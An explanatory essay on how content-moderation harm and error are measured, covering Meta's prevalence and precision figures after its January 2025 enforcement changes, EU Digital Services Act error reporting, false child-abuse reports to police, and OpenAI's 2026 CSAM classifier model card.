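Large platforms already label random samples of the content that stays up, mainly to estimate how much rule-breaking material their users see. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran something close to an experiment when it loosened its filters for less severe content and kept them in place for the worst, much as supporters of harm weighting recommend.

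### Counting views of rule-breaking content

Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook samples the content people saw and labels what broke the rules. If 10 views in a sample of 10,000 showed forbidden nudity, the prevalence of nudity would be 0.10%.

Because prevalence counts views, a post that the platform removes within a minute adds very little to it. However, prevalence doesn't measure a filter's recall. Prevalence may be low because the filter works well, because few people post such material, or because the platform's recommendations show it to few users.

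YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which it also estimates from a sample of views. It put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. YouTube's headline rate covers all its content rules together, while Meta reports a separate figure for each category.

Facebook compares prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. But regulators set different limits for different pollutants, because a concentration that is tolerable for one may be dangerous for another. Meta's separate categories partly account for such differences, but prevalence within each category does not measure severity.

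A platform could add severity weights to the measure:

weighted prevalence = Σ w_s V_s / V

Here V_s is the number of views of rule-breaking content at severity level s, w_s is the weight for that level, and V is the number of views of all content. Suppose that in every million views, 900 are of minor violations and 100 are of serious ones. In the next quarter, the figures are 600 and 200. Ordinary prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.08%, but if a serious violation counts as 10 minor ones, harm per million views rises from 1,900 units to 2,600.

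The most severe content is also the hardest to measure this way. If one view in a million shows one kind of extreme material, a sample of 100,000 views has about a 90% chance of containing none. From a sample with none, the platform could say with 95% confidence only that prevalence is below about 0.003%, 30 times the true figure.

### Which post a reviewer sees first

Platforms flag more posts than their reviewers can check promptly, so they have to decide which to review first. Facebook said in 2020 that it would order its queue by how severe the possible violation is, how widely the post is likely to spread, and how likely the post is to break the rules. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm from leaving a post up.

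| Post | Chance of breaking the rules | Expected views | Severity weight | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insult | 90% | 50,000 | 1 | 45,000 |
| Threat | 40% | 5,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Call for an attack | 30% | 200 | 1,000 | 60,000 |

Without the severity weights, the insult would rank first and the call for an attack last. The weights move the call for an attack to the top, but ranking by harm prevented per minute of review can reverse the order again. If the call for an attack takes ten minutes to assess and the others take one minute each, reviewing it prevents 6,000 units of harm per minute, compared with 45,000 for the insult. A platform that finds this unacceptable can assign some reviewers to the most severe posts only, which amounts to a separate severity tier.

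There is some evidence that better ordering helps. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combines many risk models into one ranking score and keeps adjusting how much it relies on each model. The paper reports that this raised Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%. The gain came from tracking which models were reliable, so it doesn't show how much the severity weights contribute.

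Some review queues rank by confidence, even though they appear to rank by severity. Google's Content Safety API, a tool for finding child abuse images, gives each image a review priority. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a higher priority means the image is more likely to show abuse. A reviewer who follows that order may reach a clear but less serious image before an ambiguous one that shows a child in immediate danger.

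Platforms can also shorten the review queue. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it has begun using large language models to remove posts from review queues when it is highly confident that they don't break the rules. This gives reviewers more time for the rest, but no person will look at a severe post that the model wrongly clears.

### Meta's change in January 2025

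Until January 2025, Meta's automated systems searched for violations of every severity. Meta then announced that it would keep searching for illegal and high-severity content, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It continued to look for bullying and other less severe content to hide from teenagers.

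Operators have less incentive to carry out this half of harm weighting than the other. Meta justified it by saying that its mistakes had become too common. In December 2024, it was removing millions of pieces of content every day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. That implies a precision of 80% to 90%, excluding removals during large spam attacks.

Meta has since reported fewer mistakes, but it has changed how it describes them. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) still covered only the US. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the latest edition of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) updated those figures.

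| Period | What Meta reported about mistakes |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals may have been wrong |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since the previous quarter |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Little change, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives |
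| Second quarter of 2026 | Worldwide precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

The US figures are counts of mistakes, which can fall just because a platform removes less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. If the error rate had stayed the same, the number of items wrongly removed as spam would also have halved. Removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, calls the drop in mistakes a by-product of looking for fewer violations.

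Precision is a better test because it doesn't automatically change with the number of removals. About 9% of Facebook removals were wrong in mid-2026, compared with somewhere between 10% and 20% in December 2024, so Meta may have more than halved its error rate or barely reduced it.

Another flaw in the experiment is that Meta relaxed some of its rules in the same month, including those on hateful conduct. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so the narrower definition of harm may explain some of the fall in removals and some of the stability in prevalence.

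### Views of graphic violence

Meta says the prevalence of rule-breaking content changed little in most categories. The main exception is violent and graphic content, whose prevalence on Facebook roughly tripled in a year and a half.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
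| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how samples were labelled |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each report compares one period with the previous one, so the increase looks modest in any single report. The increase means that about 1.4 million more of every billion views are of graphic content that Meta's rules prohibit.

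Meta's figures don't show how much of this came from the change in January 2025. The company directly attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the rise. This attribution is the clearest evidence of a trade-off between false blocks and misses. The much bigger figure in the third quarter coincided with a change in labelling, and Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. The 2024 and 2026 figures may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

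A small worldwide change can also hide a large local one. In the first quarter of 2025, when Meta was concentrating on mistakes in the US, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March. If the whole increase had occurred in a country with a tenth of all views, prevalence there would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points, more than doubling. Meta could show whether the increase was local by publishing prevalence for the US and for countries where it had not yet changed its enforcement.

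The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes hastily. It also asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven consequences around the world. User reports are a weak substitute for detection where people don't know how to report a post or fear the person who wrote it.

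In a more encouraging result from 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity that its older systems had missed. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, while overall precision stayed at around 90%. A better classifier can apparently reduce misses without a noticeable rise in false blocks, although false blocks for nudity could have risen without much effect on overall precision.

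The figures are least informative about the severe harms Meta said it would keep looking for. Meta sent the US clearinghouse over 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. These numbers are consistent with continued enforcement, but they could also have risen because there was more abuse, Meta caught a larger share of it, or more of the reports were wrong.

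### What Meta's own figures can't show

Meta estimates precision by relabelling a sample of the content it has removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check an item, with a third to break ties, and that the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions. The reviewers apply Meta's rules, so, as with Anthropic's biology filter, a removal can count as correct even if the post was legal and did no harm.

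The company also estimates the total number of wrong removals. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), it measures precision separately for each type of harm and adds up the results:

wrong removals = Σ N_h (1 − P_h)

N_h is the number of removals for harm h, and P_h is the precision for that harm. Using a separate precision for each harm is more careful than applying one average to everything, but the total still gives every wrong removal the same weight. It also depends mostly on spam, because Facebook removes hundreds of millions of items per quarter for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement.

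Suppose Facebook removes 300 million items as spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. Overall precision is 94.4%. If precision for violence and incitement fell to 50%, so that half of those removals were wrong, overall precision would fall only to 93.8%. The people affected might include journalists and witnesses who had posted evidence of an attack, and most of them would consider losing that evidence worse than losing an advertisement.

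Appeals also provide evidence of false blocks, but they miss most of them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts out of 10,000, 100 of those removals are appealed, and 80 of the posts are restored. Counting only restored posts would give an error rate of 0.8%, when the true rate is 10%. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025. This is consistent with fewer mistakes, but Meta was also removing less content that could be appealed.

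The number of restored posts doesn't measure only successful appeals either. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company also restores content when it finds a mistake itself or when circumstances change. People can appeal its decisions unless there are "extreme safety concerns", so appeals data may be missing for the removals where a mistake could do the most damage.

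Penalties for minor violations are much easier to undo. Meta lets users erase a first strike for a non-severe violation by completing a short course on the rules. In three months of early 2025, 80% of the Facebook users who started the course finished it. Almost half of respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke.

Outsiders have examined some of these numbers. Facebook says in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) that it gave a group of academics confidential details of how it samples and labels content. The accounting firm EY later examined Meta's metrics for the fourth quarter of 2021. EY's opinion, which appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), covers management's statements about the metrics but not the appendix that describes how Meta calculates them. Such an audit can catch a company misreporting its own measurements,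 but it doesn't establish that the company measures the right thing. Neither review covers the precision figures that Meta introduced in 2025.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

To get more comparable information, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

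The Act doesn't define an error rate, and the possible definitions give very different results. Filter A from the earlier example blocks 5,920 requests, 5,000 of them harmless. Its error rate could be the share of its blocks that were wrong (84%) or the share of harmless requests that it blocked (0.5%). If 100 of the people it wrongly blocks appeal and win, its error rate could also be the share of its blocks that the company reversed (1.7%). A company could choose the lowest of these without reporting anything false. None of the three counts the harmful requests that a filter lets through, so a filter that blocks almost nothing could score very well.

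Even the underlying counts have been hard to compare. Meta (2024) noted in its report on Facebook for April to September 2024 that it sometimes couldn't separate Facebook's data from that of its other services. In *The Digital Services Act's Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared 353 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms had submitted to a public EU database with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, and X had the worst. They did not test error rates, but unreliable counts would make any error rates calculated from them unreliable too.

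The European Commission has since introduced standard templates, which platforms had to use for data from July 2025 onwards. Meta moved its enforcement reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 to match the new reporting requirements. Common templates make it easier to find the same figure in two reports, but they help less if one company measures its mistakes by relabelling a random sample and another by counting successful appeals.

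Many of the published numbers measure activity. Facebook's August 2025 report under the Act (Meta, 2025) lists 1,965 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content, including 407 about fraud and scams, 391 about hateful conduct and 14 about child exploitation imagery. Platforms find most child exploitation imagery without an official order, so the low count does not show that the problem is minor.

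The same caution applies to trends. According to Social Media Today, Meta's EU figures for the first half of 2026 show about 19% fewer reports of hate speech on Facebook than in the previous half-year, and about 30% fewer reports of bullying and harassment. On Instagram, reports of terrorism-related content rose by almost 38%. Meta's moderation staff for the EU shrank from about 7,700 to 5,900 between two successive reports. A fall in bullying reports could mean that there was less bullying, that users had stopped reporting it, or that Meta was looking for less of it.

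Regulators could compare platforms' moderation by severity only if the law required each platform to relabel random samples of removed and remaining content in each severity tier, using the same instructions as the others. They could start with one language and two or three types of harm.

### When a false block leads to the police

Most of the scores described so far weight every false block equally. Equal weighting is a poor fit for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a platform that finds apparent CSAM closes the account and, in the US, must report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police.

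The New York Times described two such mistakes in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. Google flagged them, closed his account and reported him. Mark lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, which Google also provided.

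The San Francisco police searched Mark's Google data and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. A father in Houston had a nearly identical experience the same month, and the police cleared him too. Human review hadn't prevented either report. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos.

The two cases show that a false block can do more harm when the suspected content is more severe, though they can't show how often this happens. That extra harm raises Elkan's threshold for blocking, C_block / (C_block + C_miss). Suppose a false block and a miss are equally bad for insults, which gives a threshold of 50%, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad for child abuse images. If a false block is equally bad for both kinds of content, the threshold for child abuse images is 0.1%. If a false accusation of child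 abuse is 100 times as bad as a false block for an insult, the threshold is about 9%.

Even 9% may seem far too low for a police report. Someone who would require at least an even chance of abuse before reporting a parent treats a false report as at least as bad as a missed case. Many people would reject that comparison if they saw it stated, but many would also be horrified by a system in which ten out of eleven reports were wrong.

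Splitting the decision into stages removes much of the conflict. Sending an image to a trained reviewer does little harm to an innocent user, so a platform can use a very low threshold for review and a much higher one for closing an account or making a report. Review still does some harm, because someone has to look at a family's private photos and reviewers suffer from repeated exposure to abuse. But a criminal investigation does far more, so an evaluator should score the two stages separately.

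OpenAI responds in stages to ChatGPT users who seem to be looking for abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the system shows a warning, removes the conversation, suspends access for 24 hours and offers specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A user wrongly flagged once would lose a day's access rather than years of email.

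### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Platforms find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints. Detecting new images requires a classifier, and until late 2026 buyers had almost no published evidence of how well these classifiers worked. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that fewer than five were commercially available. They argued that without error rates, safety teams set the wrong thresholds, misdirect their reviewers or give up on the tools.

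Some classifiers are trained on confirmed abuse images. Other systems combine a nudity detector with an age estimate, and these can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or there is no explicit nudity. They also seem particularly likely to flag a photo a parent took for a doctor, which shows a naked child but no abuse.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card (a document describing a model's performance and limits) for a new classifier of this kind. The company trained and tested the classifier with help from NCMEC and offers it free to approved organisations. The card reports results offline on a labelled test set and online on images that users had uploaded.

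In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse. This is consistent with the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by about 1.9.

On these figures, the new classifier is better however an operator weighs misses against false flags, provided the abusive images the two tools find are equally severe. The older tool's precision must have been at most about 52%, because otherwise the new classifier would have had to find more abusive images than it flagged. If the older tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 showed abuse, the new classifier would flag 520, and false flags would drop from 700 to 220.

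Three companies reported results from early tests of the classifier. Reviewers for fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, a figure close to precision. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's penalties. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. None of these results can be used to predict how often the classifier would be wrong about ordinary family photos, where abuse is much rarer.

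The model card also breaks down offline recall by the child's apparent race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier flagged 61.3% of abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed images of Black children at 2.5 to 4 times the rate for other groups. Severity weights wouldn't reveal this gap, so an evaluator has to report recall separately by group, as with false blocks.

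Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and note that other developers may have similar ones that nobody can see. One of the five, Camille François, has some connection to the launch as the founding president of ROOST, a non-profit whose free review software, Coop, includes the new classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the classifier only if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This requirement makes an automatic report less likely, though the San Francisco case shows that a reviewer can repeat the classifier's mistake.

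Outsiders can't easily check developers' results, because possessing the test images is a crime in most places. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure test set, run developers' classifiers on it and report results by type of content and demographic group. The same body could add severity labels and harmless images that are easily misread, such as medical photos and pictures of children in the bath. Buyers could then see how many severe cases each classifier misses and how many innocent parents it would flag for review.
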